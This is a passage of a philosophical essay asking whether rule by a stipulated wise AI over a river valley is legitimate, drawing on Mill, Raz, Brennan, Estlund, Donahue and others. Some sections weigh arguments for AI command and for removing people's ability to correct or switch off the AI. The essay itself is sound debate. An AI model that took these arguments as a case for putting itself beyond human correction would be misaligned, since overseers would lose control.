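Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be someone's superiors. Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. Citizens can instead complain about their relation to officials, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The wise AI, by stipulation, has no other people behind it giving the orders. Everyone in the valley is equally powerless, and Kolodny accepts that people can have equal influence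 by having none, as in a lottery. His view therefore provides no objection to the AI's rule in itself. Lovett and Zuehl count this against explaining democracy by equality alone, because a society could then have everything intrinsically valuable about democracy without being a democracy.

Kolodny could drop his account's restriction to natural persons. On that account, one party subordinates another when it exercises or welcomes its greater power, or when the other submits out of fear or gratitude. People could feel fear and gratitude towards a machine, and Sparrow expects them to pander to it as cats and dogs do to us. But Kolodny also thinks that officials can use power without being superiors if, for example, they act for impersonal reasons, their decisions apply to themselves too, citizens have equal influence, and officials answer to citizens. The AI would act for impersonal reasons,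 and citizens would have equal influence because none would have any. But its own water law would not apply to it, and it would answer to nobody.

Sparks and Jayaram suggest another way in which equality might count against rule by a machine. Officials judge citizens, but citizens can also blame and resent officials, and officials feel it. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes are not allowed to reproach the upper ones. People can criticise an automated system, but blaming it makes no sense, so Sparks and Jayaram think its rule may lack something valuable in the relation between rulers and ruled. If the wise AI has something like a will, blaming it might make sense, though by stipulation it would seldom deserve blame.

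### The people who keep it running

Somebody has to build and maintain the AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that existing AI gives technology executives the power to influence elections, and that state institutions are too slow to hold those executives accountable. The wise AI has no owner who steers it, but the people who maintain it can still gain power over everyone who depends on it.

Suppose two engineers in the valley hold passwords that would let them rewrite the AI's rules, though they have never used them and never would. On Pettit's account, they dominate everyone else, as the kindly owner dominates his slave. Kolodny would see them as natural persons with enormous power over their neighbours, and the neighbours become their inferiors once they start to fear the engineers or thank them for their restraint.

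The valley could destroy the passwords. The engineers would then be ordinary citizens again, but nobody could correct or stop the AI, and republicans would say it had become the master. Or the valley could let its citizens vote as equals on whether to change the AI's rules or switch it off. Then neither the engineers nor the AI would be a master, but the AI would rule only as long as the citizens allowed it.

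## Collective achievement and growth under a good ruler

Republicans worry about what a ruler could do to its subjects, but Sean Donahue and John Stuart Mill worry that even a good ruler, by taking care of everything, would keep its subjects from achieving things themselves and from growing. Donahue thinks a people should have the chance to build its own moral record. Mill thinks citizens become duller and more selfish when they have no public business to attend to, however well someone else handles it.

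### Why the usual objections miss an AI

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, do not apply when the ruler is an AI. If such rule is still wrong, it must be wrong for another reason.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses whether experts or the public should choose the values that AI systems follow. It distinguishes instrumental objections to epistocracy, such as that it increases inequality, from non-instrumental ones, such as that it imposes values on people. Stipulating that an AI is wise answers most of the instrumental objections, but the non-instrumental ones still need an answer.

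The demographic objection is mostly instrumental. Suppose the river valley let people vote only if they passed a test on hydrology and public finance. Landowners who had gone to good schools would pass more often than labourers from the poorest streets. One version of the objection is that this electorate would represent the valley unfairly, and another is that it would pass laws that harmed the people it left out. Jason Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that neither version works even against human experts, partly because the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Neither version applies to the wise AI, because no group has more votes than another when nobody votes, and the AI gives the towns 30 units of water, while the elected assembly would have given them 25.

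Knowledge tests also cannot measure whether a voter means well. A clever landowner, for example, may use what he knows to enrich himself, whereas the wise AI has no interests of its own.

According to an older argument, each person is the best judge of her own interests, so a government that excludes her will get them wrong. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* recommends a more modest principle to people who oppose disenfranchising the incompetent: each person is a "necessary interlocutor", whom others ought to include when they deliberate about her interests. If an AI understood a household's needs better than the household did, the older argument would fail. The modest principle would still hold, but an AI in command might satisfy it without giving the household a vote, by hearing from the household before fixing the towns' share.

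Estlund requires that every reasonable point of view be able to accept a ruler's claim to expertise. This objection is harder to dismiss, though it is weaker against an AI than against an elite of citizens. After thirty years of accurate forecasts, it might be unreasonable to doubt the AI's claims about groundwater. But accurate forecasts can't show that the poorest streets deserve more water than the assembly gave them, so a farmer could reasonably trust the AI's hydrology and still doubt its sense of justice. Estlund's objection fails only if an AI could make its moral expertise as obvious as its technical expertise.

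Thomas Mulligan rejects the requirement. He argues that it would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement as well as epistocracy, and that its defenders need a better definition of a "reasonable" objection. Estlund could reply that a citizen can accept majority rule without accepting that anybody is wiser than she is. She cannot accept the AI's claim to rule in the same way, because that claim is based on the AI being wiser.

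One objection becomes stronger as the ruler becomes wiser. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimacy depends on a community of relative equals authorising its rulers conditionally. If everyone considers an AI superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to resist its judgement, so the authorisation becomes unconditional. People then defer blindly and lose some of the self-respect that comes from seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. Donahue can accept this, since he says only that the most popular objections fail. But superior judgement alone doesn't seem to cause the loss of self-respect. Patients keep theirs when they defer to surgeons whose decisions they could never check, partly because they can refuse the operation, whereas citizens cannot refuse the AI's commands.

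### A record of a people's own

Donahue argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

Individuals would still have plenty of opportunities to act well under the AI. A farmer could nurse a sick neighbour or own up to an expensive mistake, and the credit would be hers. But the valley's residents could not, as a group, take the same credit for the just division of their water, because the AI would have divided it that way whatever they were like.

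A people's achievement has to be more than a collection of individual ones. If a thousand households each leave a little water in the river because their consciences trouble them, the result is a thousand small achievements. Suppose instead that the valley's residents vote to protect its wetlands, pay wardens to guard them, and keep to the law through a drought in which farmers badly want the water. No household could have done this alone. The residents did it through shared plans, and the law and the wardens let their grandchildren continue it.

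Lovett and Zuehl's joint authorship covers much of collective achievement, but achievement also requires a good result. The farmers who vote themselves 65 units jointly author a law but achieve nothing moral by it. An achievement must also take some effort. If it rained so much that everybody in the valley always had enough water, its people would deserve no praise for nobody going thirsty.

Citizens might reasonably ask why they should care whether a just law was their own people's achievement. Alasdair MacIntyre's lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue* (1984) describes the attitude that Donahue's objection seems to need. A patriot values her nation's achievements both because they have real merit and because they are her nation's, and she does not value another nation's identical merits in the same way. Under command, the valley's law has all the merit anyone could want, but it is somebody else's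 achievement. MacIntyre's description shows that people care whose achievement something is, but not that they are right to care, and much national pride consists of taking credit for what other people did.

The British campaign against slavery is a better reason to take the idea seriously. From the 1780s, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade, and many gave up sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, though it compensated the owners and gave the enslaved nothing. The campaigners changed what their country was willing to do, against the interests of some of its richest people. A wise AI could have ended slavery by decree, sooner and on far better terms, but abolition would not then have been the British people's own achievement.

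The example also suggests finding the right answer is often the smaller part of a moral achievement. Many people knew that slavery was wrong long before Parliament acted. If the valley's farming districts read the AI's reasons and use their majority to cut their own share from 65 units to 50, they have done something difficult and admirable, even though the AI worked out the figures. Ratification also allows for this kind of achievement, as long as the farmers could have voted no. Donahue says his objection offers guidance on using digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at identifying correct decisions. For the valley, that guidance would naturally be to let the AI look for the answers and leave the people to act on them.

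Some people want AI to take over the search for moral truth as well as the decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that reflect on philosophy and change their values as they do so. If such AIs discovered that an accepted practice was as bad as slavery, they could end it without waiting for people to petition against it. The victims would be much better off, but the AIs would have made the moral progress, and Donahue's objection would apply however much progress they made.

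### Who pays for the record

The households that run out of water in August could say that they are suffering for the sake of other people's moral achievements. Britain could abolish slavery only because it had practised it, and nobody thinks that the abolition made the slavery worthwhile. Donahue's objection does not commit him to that view, because he asks for an opportunity for moral achievement, and a people can use that opportunity to avoid injustice from the start. Still, a people that is free to do right can also do wrong, and the risk falls unevenly, which in the valley means that it falls on the towns.

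The people who suffer an injustice are sometimes the ones who achieve most by ending it. From December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused for more than a year to ride the city's segregated buses. The boycott ended after the Supreme Court's unelected judges gave the decisive order, yet people rightly credit the boycotters. People can still achieve something when a correct order comes from above, if they had to fight for that order. The wise AI would give the order before anyone had to fight. Most of the boycotters would surely have preferred that, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they were better off with the struggle.

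Other victims have no share in a people's moral record. A child who dies from dirty water gains nothing when the valley's people eventually reform, and neither does a village downstream that has no vote. A people's interest in its own moral record is a poor reason to allow such harms when an AI could prevent them.

The AI's advice also affects how much blame people deserve for passing a bad law. An assembly that gives the towns too little water because it misjudged the groundwater has made an honest mistake, but one that passes the same law after reading the AI's figures has knowingly left its neighbours short of water, and that goes on its record too. So Donahue's objection is a good argument for advice where a people is likely to listen, but a much weaker one where the farming districts will outvote the towns every year.

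A people can also achieve things without making laws. In October 1943, Danes under German occupation helped more than 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden, though their elected government had resigned in August. Few acts by any people are more widely admired. A people under a wise AI would have no persecution at home to resist, but it could help strangers abroad or take in more refugees than the law required.

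This is a serious difficulty for Donahue, though how serious depends on what "adequate" opportunity means. A wise AI's laws would already demand everything that justice requires citizens to do for one another, so the people would be left mostly with generosity. They might have a splendid record of gifts and rescues without ever having decided, as a body, to stop wronging anyone. If deciding to be just is a central part of a people's moral life, generosity doesn't replace it. Someone who finds the Danish rescue as admirable as any statute will think the AI leaves a people adequate opportunity.

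Handing over power could be a moral achievement. Suppose the farming districts put the AI in command because they know they will otherwise keep taking the towns' water. That would be nobler than anything their assembly had done before. But a community's record of moral achievement has to keep growing, and their grandchildren would inherit the arrangement and have nothing comparable left to do.

### Mill's good despot

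Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) attacks the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants his opponents good laws, honest judges, fair taxes and the best people in every post. He points out that this would take an all-seeing ruler, and that a king has only twenty-four hours in his day. The wise AI would not have that problem. Mill then argues that the people living under such a ruler would be mentally passive.

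His explanation starts from the claim that few people think hard about a question when their conclusions can have no effect. Under a good despot, a few would still pursue science for its own sake, and everyone would need some practical sense to run a household. But people would know only as much about public questions as someone who has never handled a tool knows about carpentry.

Mill thinks their feelings would narrow too, because people come to care about what they act for. Someone who has nothing to do for his country stops caring about it. Even religion becomes a matter between each believer and God, concerned only with the believer's own salvation. People accept the government's decisions as they accept the weather, and give their attention to their incomes and amusements.

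Mill concludes that in a country "at all advanced in civilisation" a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has paid for his pleasures, but a good one insists on improving how they do their own work. Mild rule also leaves people unable to resist a harsher ruler later. Mill believed the Romans would have rebelled against Tiberius if two generations of gentler subjection, much of it under Augustus, had not broken their spirit.

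His evidence is thin. He relies on a few episodes from ancient history and on sweeping, prejudiced claims about "Orientals" and southern Europeans. His claim about skills is easier to believe. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an algorithm's recommendation can become the default and then the rule, until the official in charge seldom overrides it, partly because he has forgotten how. In the essay's Dutch example, a system for tracking welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The accusations are evidence against a bad system, but officials could lose the habit of judging just as easily under a good one, perhaps more easily, since they would have less reason to check it.

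### What an AI that educates could replace

Most of these arguments are instrumental, since they rest on the claim that taking part in government makes people cleverer, kinder and harder to enslave. A wise AI could look for other ways to produce the same qualities, and it could find some in Mill's own examples. He praises jury and parish service by lower-middle-class Englishmen because it made a man weigh interests other than his own and feel that he belonged to the public. Jurors and parish officers do not make laws, so the AI could keep all lawmaking for itself and still let the valley's citizens sit on juries, run the schools and manage the sluices.

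The work has to matter, though, or it will not teach anyone much. By Mill's reasoning, the members of a mock assembly would soon get bored, because their votes would have no effect. A sluice warden who makes real decisions will sometimes make worse ones than the AI would have. The AI could accept a bad decision whenever the practice did more good than the mistake did harm, as a parent lets a child cook a bad meal in order to learn. A ruler that cared about its people's growth might therefore hand back a great many decisions, but it would still choose which ones.

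Mill thought that a despot who educated his people would end his own rule, because any education that makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions. Even a Jesuit education, he wrote, gave the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy an appetite for freedom. This prediction could be false. A physician with appendicitis lets another physician operate, and well-educated citizens who had studied the AI's record might likewise let it manage the water.

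If they did not, the AI would face a choice that Mill describes. He imagines a despot who permits a free press, local self-government and elected councils but keeps the final say. Eventually the majority will oppose him. If he gives way, he is a constitutional king and no longer a despot. If he does not, he must silence the opposition or live in permanent conflict with his people until he loses. The AI could try persuasion, and we are assuming it would have good reasons. But farmers who understand why the towns need 30 units may still want the water for themselves, and then the AI has to yield or impose its law.

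Even if that day never came, Mill says, the people would know that the ruler could take back their freedoms whenever he liked. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". This is essentially the republican complaint, and because it is not about growth, no amount of education answers it.

Another part of Mill's case survives. He says that subjects of an absolute ruler exercise no will over their collective interests, which is part of what absolute rule is, not an effect of it. The valley's people could be learned, energetic and devoted to one another, and they would still be passive in this respect while the AI ruled. Josiah Ober (2012) names what may be wrong with that in *Democracy's Dignity*, where he argues that collective self-government requires civic dignity, a high standing that citizens share equally and that protects them from being humiliated or infantilised.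 An AI could rule without humiliating anyone. But if it keeps managing adults' common affairs while it improves their characters, it treats them as children, however good its lessons are.

Mill's remark that the active, self-helping character is "intrinsically the best" supports democracy less than it seems to. On that view, the character has intrinsic value, and people might develop it by exploring caves or founding businesses. Connecting it to lawmaking requires the further claim that an active person must also have a share in making the rules she lives under. Mill does think that having such a share invigorates people more than anything else, but that is another claim about effects.

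He does allow absolute power in an emergency, but only if the dictator uses all of it to remove whatever keeps the nation from governing itself. An AI would meet this condition, much as it would meet Kant's, if it taught the valley's citizens to make their own laws and then stepped down, but not if it went on educating them forever.

Mill wants people to become capable and public-spirited, while Donahue wants them, as a people, to have achieved something with those qualities. If a perfect school gave every citizen of the valley the character of Mill's ideal Athenian by age eighteen, most of Mill's argument against the AI would no longer apply. Donahue's argument would be unaffected, because the graduates would still have no part in deciding whether their valley was just.

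## The opposing case: a claim to good laws, not to writing them

Donahue and Mill both think a people is better off for running its own affairs. The households in the river valley that have no water in August could answer that citizens impose laws on one another, and that the farmers' civic growth is a poor reason to leave other people thirsty. Instrumentalists build their strongest case on this answer. They argue that citizens have a claim to good laws but no further claim to write them, so a people under a wise AI would lose nothing valuable in itself.

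### Power over other people

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004), the philosopher Richard Arneson takes from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle* the principle that things belong to the people who are good for them. The play applies this principle first to land and later to political rule. Arneson calls himself an egalitarian liberal and a democrat, not a communist, but he accepts the principle for politics. He holds that a person has a right to political power only to the extent that her having it produces the best consequences overall.

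Almost everyone now thinks it was wrong to give nobles power because of their birth. Arneson thinks it is just as wrong to hold that every member of a modern society has a right to an equal say merely by being born. A democrat can reply that equal voters, unlike nobles and their subjects, all have the same power over one another. But equal voters still decide how other people must live. Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, cites Arneson in arguing that people have basic rights to decide for themselves, but no basic right to impose rules on others.

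This argument is a problem for Lovett and Zuehl's comparison between making laws and choosing a career. A woman who becomes a nurse shapes her own life, but if she votes to give the farms 65 units of water, she also shapes the lives of people in the towns, who may ask why her good should include power over them. The best reply is that people value making some decisions that bind both themselves and others. Spouses who decide together where to live have power over each other, and few would let even an infallible adviser decide for them. But spouses chose each other and can separate, while the townspeople never agreed to share a river with the farming districts. The reply is therefore stronger for a people whose members take turns winning than for one where the same side always loses.

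Instrumentalists usually still have a good reason to give everyone a vote. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a summary of Arneson's position, gives the example that universal voting prevents corrupt elites from abusing their power. This reason does not apply to the wise AI, which is assumed to be incorruptible.

Instrumentalism is also more demanding than it first appears. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, points out that the choice between regimes is comparative, so an undemocratic regime might produce miserable results and still be the right one if every alternative would produce slightly worse results. Suppose the valley redistributed its seats fairly, and its assembly then gave the farms 51 units of water, the towns 29 and the wetlands 20. The AI would still give them 50, 30 and 20. If nothing else differed, the valley would, on this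 view, have to abolish its assembly over one unit of water. Many people who would accept the AI's rule to keep households from going thirsty would refuse it if it only improved the allocation by one unit, which suggests that they place some value on the assembly.

Arneson could answer that results include much more than water. He leaves open the standard for judging them, which could be how far people relate to one another as equals. He imagines a leader without rivals who uses his power to keep everyone else on equal terms. He contrasts this with a democracy in which a permanent majority passes laws that subordinate a minority, even though its members can all vote and speak freely. He thinks Northern Ireland under its Protestant majority in the mid-twentieth century may have been close to this. Someone who cared only about equality might well prefer the leader, unless people grovelled to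 him so much that his rule harmed equality more than his laws helped it.

The towns in the valley are in a position like that of the outvoted minority, and the AI could free them from it. But once instrumentalists count relationships among the results, Lovett and Zuehl can ask them to count joint authorship too. Instrumentalists can refuse only by arguing that making laws together is not good for the people who do it. Arneson's argument about power does not establish this, because it shows that a citizen's interest in making laws gives her no right to make them if doing so leaves her neighbours worse off, and making laws could still be good for her without giving her that right.

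### A right to competent government

Brennan defends a right that citizens hold whatever the consequences for the community as a whole. He imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. The second convicts him because its members believe bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third because he is Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if he is guilty.

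Brennan derives his competence principle from this. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if an incompetent or morally unreasonable body makes the decision. The same is true if a normally competent body makes the decision badly. For example, a jury's good decisions in all its other cases do not excuse a careless decision in one.

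Brennan applies the principle to voters, because they choose the people who can tax, jail and conscript everyone else. In an electorate of *n* people, he says, each voter has 1/*n* of the power, and anyone can ask who made that voter 1/*n* of their boss. In a valley with 100 voters, the other 99 hold 99 percent of the formal power over each voter. Brennan would let people vote only if they passed an exam, much as they must pass a test to drive.

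Brennan admits that reasonable people could object to any such exam, and for the sake of argument he accepts Estlund's view that this makes the exam unjust. But reasonable people could also object to any particular voting age. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as the voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

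A citizen, however, belongs to the electorate that rules her, while a defendant does not sit on his own jury. The jury comparison therefore captures the harm she suffers from bad decisions but omits whatever she gains by helping to make them. Brennan could reply that a defendant with one of the twelve votes on his own jury would still want the other eleven jurors to be competent. He surely would, but he might also want his own vote.

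Brennan's principle also supports rule by the wise AI less than it seems to. Brennan avoids Estlund's expert/boss fallacy by claiming only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. His principle could therefore disqualify the valley's assembly without putting the AI in its place. An assembly that met the principle's minimum standard of competence would satisfy it, even if the AI could do far better.

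The AI's advice might be enough to bring the assembly up to that minimum. Brennan describes Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports some of them. He thinks Sally might be a competent voter if she relies on her sister. By the same reasoning, a farmer who knew the AI's record and voted as it advised would be competent too. Lovett would say the farmer lacks reasons of her own and so has little autonomy, but her vote would still satisfy Brennan's principle, which only protects her neighbours from careless decisions.

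This leaves the farmers who read the AI's advice and vote for 65 units anyway. They know the poorest streets will run dry, so they are not ignorant, but they may well be morally unreasonable. Brennan's principle would then forbid anyone to enforce their law, but it would not follow that the AI should write the next one. The valley could let a court strike down such laws, or it could take seats away from the farming districts.

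### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the AI a more direct claim to obedience. Lovett and Zuehl built on his idea of personal autonomy, but his account of authority does not require people to make the orders they obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do.

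*The Service Conception* (2017) restates Raz's two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis, is that a person conforms better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she lets the authority's commands guide her than if she does not. The second, the independence condition, is that on the matter in question it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

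Suppose a farmer has to decide how much water to take in each of ten dry years. She already has several reasons to consider, since she needs a crop, the groundwater has to last, and people downstream have to drink. She would take the right amount in four of those years if she judged for herself and in all ten if she followed the AI, so the AI meets the first condition.

She would do worse if she checked each order and obeyed only when she agreed with it. In the six years when her own judgement was wrong, she would disagree with the AI and take the wrong amount, so she would again be right only four times. This is why Raz holds that an authority's orders replace the subject's own judgement about what to do. Wolff thought that a person who accepted such orders gave up her autonomy. Raz can reply that her own reasoning supports accepting them, as it supports following a guide across tidal sands.

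Orders can also help people who judge well. Suppose the valley has twenty equal farms whose owners all want to be fair, but each believes that 3.25 units is a fair share. Together they take 65 units. If they all follow a public order to take 2.5 each, they take 50. Any government that people generally obeyed could solve this problem, including an assembly. Under Raz's first condition, we compare obeying an authority with managing without it, so the condition doesn't require us to replace a tolerable authority with a perfect one. It does imply that the farmer has less reason to obey the assembly when it orders a division that leaves her neighbours without water.

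The test does not depend on who the authority is, and some of Raz's critics see this as its main fault. According to the publisher's summary of Raz's article, they argue that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Suppose the water board of the next valley understood the river better than anyone in this one. The farmer might do well to follow its figures, but it would be strange if she had a duty to obey its orders. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create the bond. If membership does, the AI may lack it just as the neighboring board does.

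Marmor, in *Authority Equality and Democracy*, argues that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. This is a strong objection to rule by a foreign board or a ruling class. It is a weaker objection to rule by the AI, because all citizens would be equally powerless. To rule out that kind of equality, Marmor's principle needs a further argument that citizens should have some power.

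### When deciding for oneself matters more

A defender of self-rule would naturally look for such an argument in Raz's independence condition. The AI might know which of two suitors a woman would be happier with, or which crop a farmer would most enjoy growing. It would still have no authority to choose for them if it matters more that they choose for themselves than that they choose correctly.

The condition seems to protect lawmaking much less. Under any of the three arrangements, the farmer can't decide for herself how the valley divides its water. If the AI doesn't decide, the assembly will, and she has one vote among 100. An instrumentalist can therefore say that the farmer has no independence to lose, since she would only exchange her neighbours' decision for the AI's. Lovett and Zuehl would answer that a citizen can share in a decision that she does not control, and that the condition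 should protect what people decide together as well as what each decides alone.

If they are right, the answer will vary with the subject. Suppose the valley's residents have to name a new bridge. An AI might find the name that would please most people for longest, but a poor choice would do little harm, and the bridge would seem less their own if they hadn't named it. Estlund doubts that people who vote on a street name exercise power over one another, since they don't coerce anybody, whereas people who vote on a speed limit clearly do. Arneson's objection to power over others therefore has little force against letting the residents name their bridge.

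Dividing the water is at the other extreme, because a mistake leaves households thirsty, often households that had no part in making it. It is hard to tell them that deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, since other people made the decision. Most laws fall between these cases. A valley might reasonably keep control of its school calendar, its festivals and the look of its towns, and also choose between water plans that were equally just. The independence condition supports self-rule in these matters, but it doesn't justify keeping control of every law, because a people that did so would often be protecting its own independence in ways that harm others.

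### Symmetrical subjection and the competence gap

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) suggests that much of what people hope for from self-rule is unattainable. He describes a Holy Grail of democratic theory, which is to show that democratic arrangements in themselves can keep people from being ruled against their will, and he thinks it is "safely hidden". A right to be subject only to one's own will would rule out slavery, but it would also rule out democracy, since every citizen is subject to the combined power of the others.

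Estlund argues that, for Rousseau, the general will makes citizens free and voting only helps to find it, so a "knowing oracle" could in principle replace the vote and leave them just as free. This reading would support rule by a wise AI, but it disregards Rousseau's insistence that a people cannot give away its right to enact its laws.

According to Estlund, democracy does offer symmetrical subjection, in which no one has legal power over another person that the other does not also have over them. He considers whether people have a right to this. If the AI counts as "someone", its command would violate such a right in two ways, because it alone would make the laws and it would not have to obey them. If it doesn't count, subjection among citizens is still symmetrical, since none of them has power over the others.

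If the AI does count, Estlund's comparison with paternalism shows how people might lose this right. By paternalism he means interfering with someone to prevent her from making prudential or moral mistakes. This is broader than the paternalism Kant condemned, in which a government decides how its subjects ought to be happy. People have a right against such interference, but Estlund thinks it lapses when the competence gap is large enough. A father may stop his four-year-old from running into the road because the child is below some threshold of competence and the mistake would be serious.

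A gap in competence would not be enough to justify taking control. A brilliant investor may not seize the savings of a neighbour who manages them sensibly, however much more she would earn with them. The neighbour is above the threshold of competence for managing his own money, so it doesn't matter how much better the investor is at it.

Estlund also uses the example of children to argue that the right to symmetrical subjection has a similar limit. Democracies deny children the vote, most likely because they would vote badly enough to make elections noticeably worse. If so, democrats already accept a competence threshold for voting, and they need to explain why it should not be higher. This is harder to explain because voters impose their mistakes on others, whereas a man who ruins his own health mostly harms himself. Estlund therefore thinks the claim to a share in ruling is far weaker than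 the claim to run one's own life.

He also identifies a possible reply for democrats. When an elected parliament bans a drug for people's own good, people who want to take it can still vote, and they have as much power over other citizens as those citizens have over them. Someone can therefore accept this kind of paternalism without accepting any exception to symmetrical subjection. So the case for extending the limit from private choices to voting depends heavily on whether adults could ever be in the position of children.

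### Are adults children beside a wise AI?

If the threshold of competence for self-government is fixed, it does not matter that a wise AI might surpass an adult by more than an adult surpasses a toddler. The valley's citizens would be exactly as good at making water laws the day after someone switched on the AI as the day before, so if they were competent enough to govern themselves before, they still would be.

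An instrumentalist can reply that the threshold is not fixed for people with power over others. A surgeon competent by the standards of 1750 could not get a licence today, because we now know how to operate with far less pain and infection. But people may still choose their own meals, even though nutritionists know much more than they did in 1750. Lawmakers have power over others, so the standard for them should rise when a wise AI becomes available, perhaps beyond what any human could meet.

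This is the best argument for treating adults as incompetent, but its own example supports a milder conclusion. When anaesthetics and antiseptics arrived, surgeons had to learn to use them, but they did not have to stop operating. Likewise, once the AI can advise the valley's assembly, a legislator who ignores its figures might be as negligent as a surgeon who does not wash. The higher standard would then require the assembly to consult the AI, not to hand over its power. The argument would justify rule by the AI only if people kept making serious mistakes after taking its advice.

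The farming districts would do just that if they voted for 65 units with the AI's figures in front of them. They may be below the threshold on the division of water. But the townspeople have not made that mistake, and command would take away their votes too. It would also take away the farmers' votes on schools and roads, which they may handle well. Estlund's proviso gives the AI a claim to particular decisions that a people keeps getting badly wrong. The valley's residents would still have to ask first whether fairer seats would solve the problem.

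Children also differ from adults in that they will outgrow their exclusion. We deny a ten-year-old the vote for eight years or so and spend much of that time preparing her to use it. Brennan thinks voting ages are only mildly unjust, partly because children can get the vote by getting older, and he notes that almost anyone who failed his exam could study and try again. Nobody could study hard enough to match a wise AI, so its subjects would be excluded for life, without the chance to qualify later that makes the other two exclusions tolerable.

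The instrumentalist may answer that permanent exclusion is acceptable for people who can never become competent, and Brennan makes a tentative exception for people with severe mental disabilities. But in 2018 and 2019, Spain, Germany and France moved the other way, ending rules that had kept many adults under guardianship from voting. They evidently did so because they thought an adult can have a claim to vote that does not depend on how well she will use it, not because they expected better laws. An instrumentalist would say that a few extra votes do little harm and that the recognition does those voters good.

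Estlund insists that democrats must answer the case for epistocracy, and he sees two ways to do it. They could show that democracy makes good enough decisions to shrink the experts' advantage, or that political equality matters more than the better decisions people would forgo for it. He doubts that equality is enough without some evidence that democracies decide well. Against human experts, democrats can use both arguments together. Against an AI stipulated to decide better than any group, they can still argue that a well-advised assembly would seldom go badly wrong, but if it did, they would have to rely on the value of equality, or of self-rule, alone.

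## Whether a correct law from outside is still imposed

Instrumentalists can admit that a people under a wise AI would not govern itself, because they think self-government has no value apart from its results. A more ambitious defence of the AI holds that its subjects would still be free in the sense Rousseau and Kant cared about. It runs as follows:

1. Accepting a proof takes away nobody's freedom.
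2. Correct laws are the ones people's own reason would choose if they knew all the facts and made no mistakes.
3. Someone who does what her own reason would choose is following herself.
4. So people who obey a wise AI's correct laws are following themselves, and nobody has imposed anything on them.

Isaiah Berlin described this rationalist argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty* to attack it. A schoolboy finds mathematical truths a nuisance until he understands why they must hold, and then no longer wants them to be different. A musician who has mastered a score does not experience the composer's notes as orders. Rationalists concluded that reasonable people would feel the same about reasonable laws.

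### Following a proof and copying the answer

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply any finite list of primes together and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so there must be another prime. A pupil who works through this proof reaches the conclusion by her own reason, while a pupil who copies the same correct answer from the back of the book relies on the book. The rationalist argument is appealing when we picture the first pupil, but most of the AI's subjects would be more like the second.

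Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, suggests a way to tell them apart. Once someone understands why a moral claim is true, she no longer believes it on another person's word, and she need not give it up if that person changes his mind. If the AI announced that the farms should get 40 units of water instead of 50, a farmer who understood the case for 50 would want to know what had changed before she agreed.

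The argument is also too quick to equate what a person's reason would choose with what she has chosen. In 1955, about 83 percent of Swedish voters wanted to keep driving on the left. Parliament later decided to switch to the right, as in neighbouring countries, and traffic changed sides in 1967. Suppose that one of those voters would have supported the switch if she had studied the question properly. Parliament then did what her reason would have chosen, but it still overruled her, perhaps rightly. One can deny that it overruled her only by treating her better-informed self as the real voter, which Berlin objected to.

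### Doing right on someone else's word

Moral deference is believing a moral claim purely because someone else says it is true. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone who asks a friend whether it is permissible to eat meat and simply believes the answer. Nobody objects to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer, or to thinking through the friend's arguments. But accepting the friend's moral verdict without considering the reasons for it seems odd, even if the friend is right.

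Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. A farmer who understands why the wetlands should get 20 units can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out that the wetlands need more water if she is told that the groundwater is falling, and she can supply the reason if she is told only the conclusion. She can also do this in similar cases, such as a marsh in the next valley. People acquire these abilities through practice, so the AI could not pass them on just by announcing the right division.

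On this view, an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right acts rightly, perhaps with good motives, but his action lacks moral worth. Philip Nickel similarly argues in *Moral Testimony and its Authority* (2001) that morally good actions must rest on a recognition of the moral reasons for them.

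Other philosophers see little wrong with moral deference. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Paulina Sliwa's example of a man who sees a drowning child, worries about his expensive new suit and asks a friend what to do. Sliwa thinks the trouble is that he doesn't know something so basic, not that he asks. Hills also discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they tell him that a man is sexist, even if he cannot see why. The valley's farming districts may be just as bad at recognising when they are being unfair to the towns.

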